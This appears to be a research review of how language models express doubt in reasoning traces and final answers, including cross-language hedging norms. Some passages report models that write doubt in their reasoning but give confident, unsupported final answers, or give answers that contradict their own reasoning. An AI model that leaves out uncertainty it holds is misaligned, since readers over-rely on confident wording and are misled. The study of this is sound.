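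Despite these low figures, Qwen3-32B seems to use different hedges for strong and mild doubt. In its results, "probably" had a higher value than "possibly" on all 11 datasets. Finer distinctions between hedges carry little information, yet a rank correlation counts every swap among near-synonyms such as "probably", "likely" and "presumably" as inconsistency.

Agreement among repeated answers is also an imperfect measure of confidence. In one example, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was uncertain whether the handball player Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, and this method gave the sentence an internal confidence of 1.00. A model that expresses the same doubt every time can get the highest confidence score.

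### From the trace to the answer

No published study appears to have coded hedges in both the trace and the answer of the same responses, so it is unknown how often a "maybe" in the trace carries over to the answer. The studies of answers by Sadi and colleagues and by Liu and Cohan can't be used to estimate this, because both kept reasoning to a minimum.

An answer doesn't need to repeat doubts that were resolved in the trace. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, the final "maybe" led to a correction, so the reply could reasonably omit it. A useful study would have to separate resolved doubts from those still open when the reasoning ended.

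The closest evidence concerns questions that have no answer, where the model should say so. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on questions that lacked a necessary piece of information, and checked each step of their reasoning for doubt about whether the question could be solved. Most of the models expressed this doubt very early, but only a very small portion of these doubts led to a final answer that declined the question. This directly measures how often doubt in the reasoning fails to reach the final answer, but it concerns refusals rather than hedges, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

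In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) found a similar loss in models that answer questions about videos. Their test pairs a video that shows how a physical event ends with a nearly identical one that hides the ending or stops before it. The right response to the second video is that the outcome can't be known. They examined about 100 confident but unsupported responses per model and noted whether the trace contained doubt that the answer left out. This was most common in the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, at 24% of the responses examined.

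This figure doesn't show how often doubt in the trace fails to reach the answer, because the sample contains only failures. Suppose 24 of 100 confident failures had doubt in the trace. If another 200 traces with doubt ended in a refusal to guess, the doubt reached the answer in 200 of 224 cases. If only five more ended that way, it reached the answer in 5 of 29.

Pramono and colleagues also report that reasoning did not increase abstention more in models whose traces contained more doubt. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL had the most doubt in its traces, yet it abstained on 72% of one set of unanswerable questions, compared with 82% for the version without reasoning. The comparison covered only three pairs of models, and in another pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning raised abstention by 4 to 13 points.

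A plain instruction to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient made far more difference, raising the abstention rate of the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL from 29% to 74%. *AbstentionBench* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models were more accurate but worse at abstaining, and that a prompt encouraging abstention helped. Together with Tao and colleagues' results, this suggests that models often have some indication of doubt that they omit from their answers by default.

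Reasoning seems to improve expressed confidence on questions that have an answer. Tao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on SimpleQA with no reasoning and with its default of about 1,000 reasoning tokens. The hedges in its answers were more reliable with reasoning, whether or not the prompt asked for them. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of other models, and traced the gain to adjustments made during the reasoning. Podolak and Verma's experiment with stated confidence suggests the same. So some of the doubt in the reasoning probably reaches the answer, at least when a model has to give a number. But more reasoning can also change which answer the model gives, so better hedges in the answer don't prove that particular doubts carried over from the trace.

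An answer can also express doubt when the reasoning trace does not. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) studied models that could answer true, false or "Unknown". When the models chose "Unknown" for questions that had an answer, 22.1% of the traces were noncommittal, 40.6% pointed to the correct answer and 37.4% pointed to its opposite. Most traces therefore reached a conclusion, and about half of those conclusions were correct. The models may have chosen "Unknown" because the prompt offered it rather than because of any doubt in their reasoning.

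## Why correct reasoning also contains doubt

In Pandey and colleagues' study, about 70% of the traces that led to a correct answer contained at least one hedge. One reason is that models hedge on hard questions whether or not they solve them. They also hedge on sound steps, and some hedges lead to the correction that makes an answer right.

### Reasoning models voice more doubt

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured doubt in 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight were reasoning models ("thinking models" in the paper) and seven were ordinary ones. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviors each response contained. One of these, "uncertainty acknowledgment", covers any expression of doubt, ambiguity or confusion, such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure".

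For each behavior they calculated a lift:

lift = P(correct | behavior present) − P(correct | behavior absent)

On the three text benchmarks, 51.4% of responses with doubt were correct, compared with 65.3% of those without, a lift of −13.9 points. On three benchmarks with images, the lift was −16.1 points. The table shows how often responses from the two kinds of model contained doubt and how often they were correct.

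| Benchmark | Doubt, reasoning models | Doubt, ordinary models | Correct, reasoning models | Correct, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles (images) | 85.1% | 27.5% | 36.5% | 29.7% |
| MMMU (images) | 68.9% | 10.6% | 59.2% | 52.4% |
| MathVista (images) | 51.6% | 7.2% | 77.5% | 66.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 52.8% | 10.2% | 51.4% | 51.5% |
| MATH-500 | 43.5% | 8.1% | 81.4% | 74.3% |
| LogiQA2 | 25.0% | 3.9% | 54.1% | 58.4% |

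Reasoning models voiced doubt three to seven times as often as ordinary models, but their accuracy was at most 11 points higher, and on LogiQA2 it was lower. Training had greatly increased a behavior that is only weakly associated with wrong answers. On the text benchmarks, doubt appeared in 30.8% of wrong responses and 20.1% of right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.55.

Pooling reasoning models with ordinary ones makes the link look weaker. On the image benchmarks, doubt had a lift of −30.2 points among reasoning models and −24.8 among ordinary ones, but −16.1 for the two combined. Reasoning models' responses contain more doubt and are also more often correct on these benchmarks, so pooling partly cancels the negative relation found within each group. Nyandwi and colleagues also tested seven frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, using only the visible responses, and found a lift of −23.2 points.

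The contrasting label, "confidence calibration", means that the certainty a model expresses matches the strength of its reasoning. It had a lift of +79.6 points on the text benchmarks, but this figure is hard to trust because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it applied the labels. A model that expresses doubt about weak reasoning and then gets the answer wrong is well calibrated. Yet GPT-4o found doubt in 30.8% of the wrong responses and calibration in only 0.6%. It seems to have used the calibration label mostly for reasoning that turned out to be right. The doubt labels are probably more reliable because they depend on visible wording. Three other LLM judges agreed with GPT-4o on them fairly well, with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.79.

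### Difficulty as a common cause

The table suggests that question difficulty could explain the negative lift. On the image benchmarks, reasoning models expressed the most doubt where they got the fewest answers right. A hard question can produce both doubt and an error, even when the doubt is unrelated to the error.

Results for models of different sizes fit this explanation. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, the share of MathVista responses that contained doubt fell from 66.7% at 2 billion parameters to 43.7% at 32 billion. In the ordinary version, the share stayed between 8% and 15%. The questions were the same at every size, but they are easier for a larger model.

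Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in their study of epistemic verbalization. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote "wait" 75% more often than one with 14 billion, and "perhaps" 235% more often. These are raw counts, and the smaller model also wrote longer responses, so the two models differ less in their rate of hedging.

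A researcher can separate difficulty from error by having one model attempt the same question many times. Suppose a model expresses doubt in 20% of its attempts at an easy question and 80% of its attempts at a hard one. It gets 90% of the easy attempts and 30% of the hard attempts right, whether or not it expresses doubt. If we pool 100 attempts at each question, 42% of the attempts with doubt are right, compared with 78% of those without. The lift is −36 points, even though doubt is unrelated to success on either question. Comparing attempts at each question separately gives the correct lift of zero.

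Nyandwi and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-4B, using eight attempts at each of 250 MATH-500 problems. For every problem that had attempts both with and without doubt, they took the accuracy of the attempts with doubt minus the accuracy of those without, then averaged these differences across problems. For the reasoning version, the average was +0.6 points (95% interval −2.1 to 3.4), so attempts with doubt were right about as often as the others. For the ordinary version, it was −9.4 points (−16.8 to −2.8), so they were right less often. In a similar test on MathVista, neither version of a related image model showed a clear difference.

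For this reasoning model, then, doubt did little to predict which attempts would fail among attempts at the same question. But the test is less sensitive than it looks, because the model got about 88% of its attempts right. It probably solved many problems all eight times, and each of those problems adds a zero to the average regardless of what the model wrote.

The result also seems to conflict with that of Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who found more hedges in wrong responses than in right ones to the same question. But they measured how frequent hedges were, while Nyandwi and colleagues recorded only whether a response contained any doubt, so the results can both hold if wrong responses contain more hedges but are no more likely to contain at least one. The studies also used different models, and the pattern may vary between them. In case studies of Qwen3-8B on competition problems, *Revisiting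 the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" may even be more common in correct traces. Because this observation comes from individual traces, it shows that the opposite pattern occurs but not how often.

Comparing a model's repeated attempts at the same question doesn't control for the quality of each attempt. A model that happens to start with a good method has less reason to hedge and is more likely to finish correctly. So even if wrong attempts clearly contained more hedging than correct ones, this would not prove that the model had detected its mistake.

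### Doubt about sound steps

Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of self-correction. A reactive correction follows a visible error, such as a negative angle or a result that violates a condition in the problem. In a proactive correction, the model expresses doubt about an earlier step without any such sign. In four reasoning models, 22% to 35% of successful self-corrections were proactive. Each ordinary model corrected itself in fewer than 1% of its 4,800 responses.

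To measure how often doubt was justified, Kim and colleagues took another 80 responses from each reasoning model, all containing doubt without a visible error. They gave GPT-5 the correct answer and the reasoning up to the doubt, and had it judge whether the reasoning was on a wrong path at that point. Precision is the share of doubts that occurred on a wrong path.

| Model family | Precision, smaller model | Precision, larger model |
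|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek (7 and 32 billion parameters) | 37.3% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3 (8 and 14 billion parameters) | 20.5% | 15.8% |

On average, 24.4% of the doubts interrupted reasoning that already contained an error. About three out of four interrupted reasoning that was correct so far, so a doubt was usually not a sign of error.

Even with a precision of 24.4%, the doubts may be informative. That depends on how often the models are on a wrong path when they express no doubt, which the paper doesn't report. If that figure is 10%, a wrong path is more than twice as likely when a model expresses doubt, but at 24% it is about equally likely either way. The missing figure also complicates the comparison between models. Kim and colleagues describe the DeepSeek models as better calibrated than the Qwen3 models, but a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer wrong paths to doubt, so its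 precision can be lower even if it is equally good at detecting them. The result may also depend on whether the sample included responses with a wrong final answer, which the paper doesn't say.

Kim and colleagues argue that imprecise doubt is still useful because many failures produce no contradiction to alert the model. They had GPT-5 check wrong answers from ordinary models for "reasoning collapse", which includes endless loops, invented facts and drifting to a different problem. It found collapse in 50% to 83% of them, depending on the model and benchmark. In one example, Qwen3-8B-Base wrote an algebraic identity at step 7 and was still repeating it at step 245. A false alarm adds only a few sentences of checking, which is less harmful than getting the answer wrong because an error went unnoticed. At the average precision, about one in four of a model's checks would question a path that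 was actually wrong.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The model repeatedly wrote that it needed another approach, so it had detected a problem. It failed because it never found a different approach, and it isn't clear that more doubt would have helped it find one.

### How a written doubt can change the answer

Suppose a model's internal activity reflects that its last step may be wrong. If the model just writes the next line of algebra, the text contains no sign of the problem. Writing "Wait, is that correct?" instead adds the question to the model's input, and in the text models learn from, a check often follows such a question.

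Kim and colleagues express this in terms of entropy, the measure of spread behind semantic entropy. With Y for the final answer, s for the text so far and v for the written doubt, they state that

H(Y | s, v) ≤ H(Y | s)

so adding the doubt leaves the model no less certain about the answer. They then assume that whenever the entropy is above some threshold η, a written doubt lowers it by at least δ. If the model writes a doubt with a probability of at least ρ at each step, the expected number of steps until the entropy reaches the threshold is at most

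(H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

where H₀ is the entropy at the start. With H₀ = 2, η = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the limit is 300 steps. Occasional doubt is therefore enough, even if no error ever becomes visible.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that doubt brings the model closer to a settled answer. A settled answer can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues define entropy by the model's own predictions, so a model that is certain of a false answer has an entropy of zero.

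An assessment that the model doesn't write down could still affect later text, because the model computes it from the text so far and can in principle compute it again at the next step. Strictly speaking, writing the doubt down adds no new information, but it plausibly helps by making the assessment easier to use and by steering the model toward checking.

### Inserting, blocking and multiplying doubt

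Kim and colleagues tested this more directly by inserting doubt into failed attempts. They collected all wrong attempts by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on three mathematics benchmarks and cut each one off after 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length. From each cut, the model wrote four continuations with nothing inserted, as a control, and four after each of four phrases, such as "Hmm, I'm not sure this is right."

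Around 15% of the failed attempts reached the right answer when given a minimal cue such as "Wait, is that correct?", which didn't identify the mistake or indicate that there was one. Recovery was rarer after later cuts, and it fell fastest in the control runs, which almost never recovered after a cut at 90%. The benefit of a cue was therefore clearest near the end of an attempt. The choice of cue made little difference, though "wait" did slightly better than "hmm".

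This is good evidence that adding a sentence can change the outcome, but it is less clear that the doubt causes the change. All four phrases expressed doubt or introduced a second look, so there was no neutral phrase for comparison. A model stuck in a loop might escape after any new sentence. The 15% also includes attempts that would have recovered without the added sentence, especially after early cuts.

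The experiment covers only failed attempts, so it can't show how the phrase would affect correct ones. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 attempts right. Correcting 15% of the 300 failures adds 45 correct answers. If the phrase also led the model to abandon more than 45 of its 700 correct answers (about 6.4%), it would lower accuracy overall.

Kim and colleagues also blocked nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", while two distilled DeepSeek models solved problems, and performance dropped by around 10%. Fine-tuning that suppressed doubt also lowered accuracy. The blocked models sometimes used substitutes such as "hold on" and "let me verify", so the test may understate the importance of doubt. But "check" and "might" can be used without expressing doubt, and blocking nine other common words might also have lowered performance somewhat.

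If removing doubt hurts, adding more might help. Nyandwi and colleagues instructed Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step and to add caveats even when it was fairly confident. In a second prompt, they asked it to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant body of knowledge and notice missing information.

| Benchmark | Correct, no instruction | Correct, doubt at every step | Correct, second prompt |
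|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8% | 80.2% | 90.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 58.4% | 46.3% | 62.0% |
| GPQA | 49.1% | 45.6% | 49.8% |

Constant doubt lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, although the drop on GPQA could be due to chance. The prompts changed several things at once, so the amount of doubt may not explain all the differences in accuracy. On the MMLU-Pro questions, for example, the second prompt raised accuracy while the share of responses with doubt stayed about the same, at 62% compared with 60%.

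These results are compatible with the rescued attempts. Kim and colleagues inserted doubt only where the model was known to have failed, so rechecking was always warranted. A model that doubts every step, including the correct ones, can't use its doubt to choose which steps to recheck.

### Doubt that is settled and doubt that lasts

Two reasoning traces with the same number of hedges can differ in what follows each hedge. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, using a theory that Alan Schoenfeld developed from recordings of people solving mathematics problems aloud. They used GPT-5 to sort the sentences of reasoning traces into eight types, and its labels agreed with human labels on about 86% of sentences. The types include "explore" sentences, which try out possibilities and often contain "maybe" or "suspect", and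 "monitor" sentences, which comment on progress, as in "this is getting messy". "Analyze" sentences work on the structure of the problem, and "verify" sentences check a result.

Li and colleagues fitted a regression on 500 traces from five reasoning models to predict whether the answer was correct. The table shows some of the weights. Positive weights go with right answers and negative ones with wrong answers.

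| Feature of the trace | Weight |
|---|---|
| Exploring, then monitoring | +0.41 |
| Exploring, then analyzing | +0.31 |
| Monitoring, then analyzing | +0.28 |
| Exploring, then answering | −0.41 |
| Exploring, then verifying | −0.45 |
| Share of the trace spent exploring | −0.54 |

Answers were more often correct when exploration led back to analysis, and more often wrong when exploration was long or ended directly in an answer. This supports the idea behind the hedge-to-verify ratio, that doubt signals error mainly when it is left unresolved. But the ratio also treats verifying as a good sign, whereas the weight for verifying links it to wrong answers. Li and colleagues suggest that in these cases the model was checking an idea before it had worked it out.

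The individual weights are uncertain because the regression selected from about 75 overlapping features using only 500 traces. It also didn't control for problem difficulty, and a hard problem could easily cause both long exploration and a wrong answer.

Evidence on explicit self-correction is also mixed. When the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B attempted the same problem repeatedly, accuracy was 26.7 points higher in attempts where it revised an earlier step than in its other attempts. Doubt alone made almost no difference. But GPT-4o, which labeled the attempts, had access to the answers and may have been more likely to label a revision as a correction when the attempt succeeded. Wang found no clear relation between self-correction and success in traces from either visual puzzles (p = 0.15) or relational reasoning (p = 0.16).

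### Confident and uncertain phrases along the trace

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Before You Fail*, tracked doubt throughout each reasoning trace. They gave four reasoning models about 120 competition mathematics problems and divided each trace into stages (for example, 50). In each stage they measured the density of confident phrases, such as "no mistake" and "I think that's it", and of uncertain ones, such as "I'm stuck" and "not entirely sure".

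Traces with correct answers contained uncertain phrases, but confident ones were more common and became more frequent at an increasing rate. In traces with wrong answers, uncertain phrases were more common and their frequency leveled off. The balance between the two kinds therefore distinguished correct traces from wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a rule that scores reasoning by the fraction of stages in which uncertain phrases are denser. For example, seven of the first ten stages gives a score of 0.7. The rule predicts failure if the score exceeds a threshold. Using separate data to choose the phrases, set the threshold and test the rule, they found that it was right 86% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right for 56% to 77% of the questions, depending on the model.

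A simpler comparison was based on which kind of phrase was more common near the end. For all four models, every answer was wrong when uncertain phrases were more common. This test can still miss many errors. GPT-oss-20B solved about 75% of the questions, and 80.2% of its answers were right when confident phrases were more common. If both figures refer to the same questions, the test identified only about a quarter of the model's wrong answers.

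The study can show only so much about hedges because Zhang and colleagues chose its phrases for their ability to predict correctness, and the confident list includes "yes" and "therefore". When they dropped half of the phrases at random, average accuracy fell from 85% to 67%. They also built a system that stops the model when failure seems likely. For three of the models, it reportedly stopped every attempt that would have failed and none that would have succeeded. That result is hard to reconcile with a signal that is right about 86% of the time.

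Question difficulty is a confounder here too, because each model attempted each question only once. For GPT-oss-20B, the signal was strong after 2% of the trace, when there was little reasoning that could have gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues could predict failure from the model's internal activity before it wrote anything, with at least 96.7% accuracy on the mixed set of problems, though they acknowledge that this may partly reflect how hard the question is. Early doubt may therefore have more to do with the question's difficulty than with a mistake in the reasoning.

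Researchers can also measure a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, without relying on hedging words. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) did this for five models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. They summarized each trace by its average uncertainty at the beginning, middle and end, how steeply uncertainty fell, and how closely the decline followed a straight line. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct traces than in incorrect ones, and the decline strayed further from a straight line.

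These features predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81 on school mathematics problems, but were close to chance for some models on logic puzzles. Kim and colleagues found that when two Qwen models worked on competition problems, their token uncertainty fell at similar rates in right and wrong solutions. The shape of the decline seems to help predict correctness on some tasks but not on others.

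### Settling on an answer too early

Even when a trace contains little doubt, the model may have chosen its answer before reasoning. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting traces at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of their length, and asking the model for its final answer at each point. They measured confidence at each point as the share of answers that matched the one given after the full trace. If confidence rises gradually, the reasoning probably contributes to the answer, but if it is high from the start, the trace may only justify a choice the model had already made.

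They measured the rise in confidence by its rank correlation with position in the trace, and called confidence premature when the correlation was below 0.4. Another model, o3-mini, then searched each trace for flaws such as contradictions and unsupported claims. The table shows the average number of flaws per trace for two 32-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Flaws, premature confidence | Flaws, gradual confidence |
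|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Traces with premature confidence had more flaws on every benchmark, but the difference was large only on CSQA. Among correct traces in a CSQA comparison with a slightly higher cutoff, 12.5% of those with premature confidence had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. So a model can be confident and right even when its written reasoning doesn't support the answer.

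The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. One CSQA question asked which idea a man would not like. The model wrote that he would probably favor option D, then chose option A. Wherever the reasoning was cut off, at least 92% of the model's early answers were already A. Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but if the man would like D, that is a reason to rule it out, so the example is weaker than they suggest.

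The correlation measures whether confidence rises, not how high it is, so a model that wavers between answers for most of the trace can score as low as one that had high confidence from the start. The judge may also have been too strict, since it found at least one flaw in 67% of the correct MuSR traces.

Gai and colleagues didn't count hedges, so it is unknown whether traces with premature confidence contain fewer of them. They may not, because a model could write "maybe" and "let me check" throughout a trace and still give the same answer wherever the trace was cut. Counting hedges would then overstate how much the model had deliberated.

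## Hedging in languages other than English

All the word lists described so far are English. Translating them isn't enough to count hedges in another language, because languages differ in how often their speakers hedge and in what a hedge conveys.

### Japanese, German and Mandarin hedges

Many Japanese hedges are verb forms rather than separate words. Fujimura-Wilson's examples in *Use of Hedges in English and Japanese* include "kamoshirenai" ("may" or "might") and "kangaerareru" ("can be thought"), which is common in the results sections of research articles. "Can" is also often a suffix, as in "taberareru" ("can eat"), so a program looking for a separate word for "could" would miss it.

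Some Japanese verb endings also make distinctions that disappear in translation. Both "yoo" and "rashii" become "seems" or "appears" in English. Filipović, Brown and Engelhardt explain in *Evidentiality in L2 learners and native speakers of Japanese and English* that "yoo" usually marks a judgment based on what the speaker has seen, while "rashii" marks information from a less direct source, such as another person. A speaker who trusts that person can use "rashii" and still be quite sure. Speakers also use such endings to be polite when they have no doubt.

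Japanese can also contain fewer hedges than English. In conversation, Japanese speakers soften what they say with hedges such as "omou" ("I think") and "kana" ("I wonder"), both examined in *Hedges in Japanese Spoken Discourse* (Lauwereyns, 2000). In research articles, however, Fujimura-Wilson counted 8.7 hedges per 1,000 words in Japanese and 25.8 in English articles by native speakers. The comparison used only ten articles per group, and Japanese has no spaces between words, so the rate depends partly on how the text is divided into words. Filipović and colleagues warn that the typically indirect Japanese speaker is a stereotype.

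*To hedge or not to hedge* (Kranich, 2011) found that German writers hedge less than English writers in popular science. The difference is especially large for words like "maybe", and German writers prefer words like "probably". German translations of English articles fall in between, so the amount of hedging in a German text can depend on whether it was translated from English.

Mandarin academic writing also seems to contain fewer hedges than English. *Hedging and boosting in abstracts of applied linguistics articles* (Hu and Cao, 2011) compared 649 abstracts and found markedly more hedges in English-medium journals than in Chinese-medium ones. Individual words can also be ambiguous. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements in five languages, notes that the Mandarin "děngděng" can mean "wait" or "et cetera". It usually meant "wait" in a sample of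 reasoning traces, but a program that always counts it as "wait" could be wrong when an answer lists examples.

Even a good translation may not convey the same degree of doubt. In *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, Doupnik and Richter (2003) asked American and German-speaking accountants to interpret uncertainty terms from international accounting standards. Some of the German speakers read the terms in German and others in English. The three groups interpreted the terms differently, and the reader's language and culture had a more pervasive effect than the translation.

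### The same questions in five languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether models follow these norms. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt contained ten example answers, each followed by a short comment. Five comments sounded certain ("It must be C") and five uncertain ("It could be D"), using phrases that crowdworkers had suggested for each language. Three raters per language labelled GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on their ratings labelled the Llama models' phrases.

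In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's markers were weak, compared with about 4% in English. Strong markers made up 80% of markers in Mandarin and 53% in German, compared with 42% in English. These differences broadly match the norms that Rathi and colleagues take from earlier linguistic research, in which Japanese speakers hedge by default and German and Mandarin speakers use more boosters.

A translated word list would get the strength of some phrases wrong. Raters judged "I think" weak in Japanese ("to omou") but moderate in German ("ich denke") and French ("je pense"). They judged "it is likely" moderate in English, but its usual German translation, "es ist wahrscheinlich", weak. Some of these differences may come from the raters, since each language had its own. Agreement among them was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.26 for Mandarin and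 0.37 to 0.45 for the other languages.

The next table compares the error rate of strongly worded answers with the model's error rate on the whole question set.

| Language | GPT-4o replies with a marker | GPT-4o, all wrong | GPT-4o, strong and wrong | Llama 70B, all wrong | Llama 70B, strong and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29% | 19% | 11% | 33% | 36% |
| French | 89% | 24% | 16% | 42% | 43% |
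| German | 55% | 22% | 15% | 66% | 66% |
| Japanese | 77% | 23% | 15% | 54% | 53% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 18% | 44% | not given |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 18% of the time in Mandarin and 11% in English. Part of this gap arose because GPT-4o made more errors overall in Mandarin. The error rate for strongly worded answers was about 41% lower than the overall rate in English and 26% lower in Mandarin, so strong wording predicted correctness somewhat in both languages, but less well in Mandarin.

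The Llama models' accuracy hardly differed between weak and strong markers, and the larger model's strongly worded answers were wrong about as often as its answers overall. The smaller model got 77% of the German questions wrong, slightly more than the 75% expected from guessing among four options. Llama 3.1 officially supports German, so a problem with the prompts or the scoring may have contributed to that result.

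The shares of weak and strong markers call for some caution because Rathi and colleagues excluded replies without a marker, which made up 71% of GPT-4o's English replies and 77% of its Mandarin ones. When all replies are counted, strong markers appear in roughly 12% in English, 19% in Mandarin and 29% in German, so German rather than Mandarin has the most. Weak markers appear in about 45% in Japanese and 1% in English, a difference too large for the excluded replies alone to explain.

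The prompts may also have created some of the pattern. If the Japanese crowdworkers suggested milder phrases than the English crowdworkers did, a model that hadn't learned Japanese norms would still seem to follow them if it copied the examples. The models wrote each comment after choosing an answer, so the results don't show how much they would hedge unprompted or in a reasoning trace.

All three models date from 2024, and differences in hedging between languages can change from one model version to the next. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) counted uncertainty markers in answers to questions about short social stories. GPT-3.5 used more of them in German than in English, but GPT-4 used more in English.

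### How readers respond

Rathi and colleagues also tested how readers respond to the markers. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question was followed by the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the answer. Participants chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer later. Because each person did the task in both languages, differences between groups of people can't explain a change in behavior between languages.

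Participants relied on strongly worded replies 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. They also relied more on weak and moderate markers in Japanese than in English, while German and French did not differ significantly from English. The Japanese speakers thus treated a hedge as less of a warning when they read it in Japanese, perhaps because they were used to hedges on claims the speaker didn't doubt.

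More hedging therefore doesn't necessarily protect readers. Suppose a model hedges 60 of 100 answers in Japanese and 5 of 100 in English. Readers use 79% of the unhedged answers in Japanese and 66% in English. Suppose they also use 50% of the hedged answers in Japanese and 30% in English. They would then use about 62 of the Japanese answers and 64 of the English ones, even though the model hedges twelve times as often in Japanese. The rates for hedged answers are invented because Rathi and colleagues show those results only in charts.

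Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk to readers by multiplying how often readers rely on strongly worded answers by how often those answers are wrong. By this estimate, readers would accept wrong answers in 11.7% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers in Japanese and 7.5% in English. These figures don't give the risk per question, because they leave out how often the model uses strong wording. GPT-4o used it less often in Japanese than in German.

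Hedging can also make a correct answer less persuasive. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a model's reply to a user who had repeated it. Some replies refuted the statement explicitly, while others corrected it indirectly, with hedges or other softening. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably changed beliefs in the right direction. They rated the false statement inaccurate 29% of the time after an indirect correction, compared with 47% (English) and 44% (German) after an explicit one.

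Chinese speakers, by contrast, changed their beliefs significantly only after replies that first affirmed the statement and then corrected it indirectly. With four kinds of reply and three languages, each group had only about 25 people, and the Chinese speakers were more educated than the others, so the result does not establish that Chinese readers understand indirect corrections better.

### Reasoning traces

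A reasoning trace isn't always in the language of the question, so a program that counts hedges first has to identify the trace's language. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that over 98% of traces were in English for every model with visible traces except Mistral Small 4, which reasoned in Hindi, German and Chinese when asked in those languages. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) found that the share of traces in Japanese on Japanese riddles ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. An English word list may therefore work for the reasoning behind a Hindi answer but not for the answer itself.

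The language a model reasons in can also change how it reasons. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B checked its work and abandoned failed approaches more often when it reasoned in English than when it reasoned in the language of the question. It also got more answers right in English. The extra checking may have caused the improvement, or the model may just be better at mathematics in English.

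In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) examined which features of a reasoning trace correlate with correct answers in ten languages. Four small reasoning models attempted school-level problems and harder competition problems from the AIME, and the analysis used only traces in the same language as the question. GPT-4o assigned each step to one of eight types. The "uncertainty management" type covers steps that express confusion, reconsider earlier work or propose another plan. A larger share of these steps was generally associated with lower accuracy, in English and in other languages.

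Other features had opposite associations with accuracy in different languages. On the school-level problems, more self-checking went with higher accuracy in English but lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. In one example, a model added up the DVDs bought by eight customers. In English, it checked the number of customers once and reached the correct total of 7. In Swahili, it kept returning to steps it had already settled, with phrases such as "Subiri" ("Wait") and "Hmm", and ended with 10. An English word list would count the "hmm" but miss the "subiri".

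Ki and colleagues also looked for patterns they had not defined in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a text's numerical representation into a few recurring patterns, and had GPT-4o describe each pattern. On the AIME problems, accuracy was 12 points lower in Bengali when the reasoning repeatedly corrected earlier steps, and 17 points lower in Spanish when it frequently used "Wait". In English, accuracy was 14 points higher when the reasoning re-evaluated earlier steps.

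The contrast between Bengali and English is weaker than it looks. A trace with many corrections may have contained more mistakes to correct, whereas a model can re-evaluate a step that was right. The English pattern was present in 99% of the examples, so there were very few without it to compare against. Ki and colleagues also chose to present the patterns that overlapped least between languages, which makes the languages look more different than they are.

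No published study appears to have counted hedging words in non-English traces and compared the counts with accuracy. The closest test is another experiment by Ki and colleagues. They had each model write 32 traces for every problem, selected the trace with the largest share of uncertainty steps, and checked whether its answer was right. The table compares this method with choosing a trace at random and choosing the one with the most steps, for the AIME problems in the nine languages other than English.

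| Model | Right, random trace | Right, most uncertainty | Right, most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 18.3% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 24.4% | 20.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.7% | 31.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.8% | 38.3% | 39.0% |

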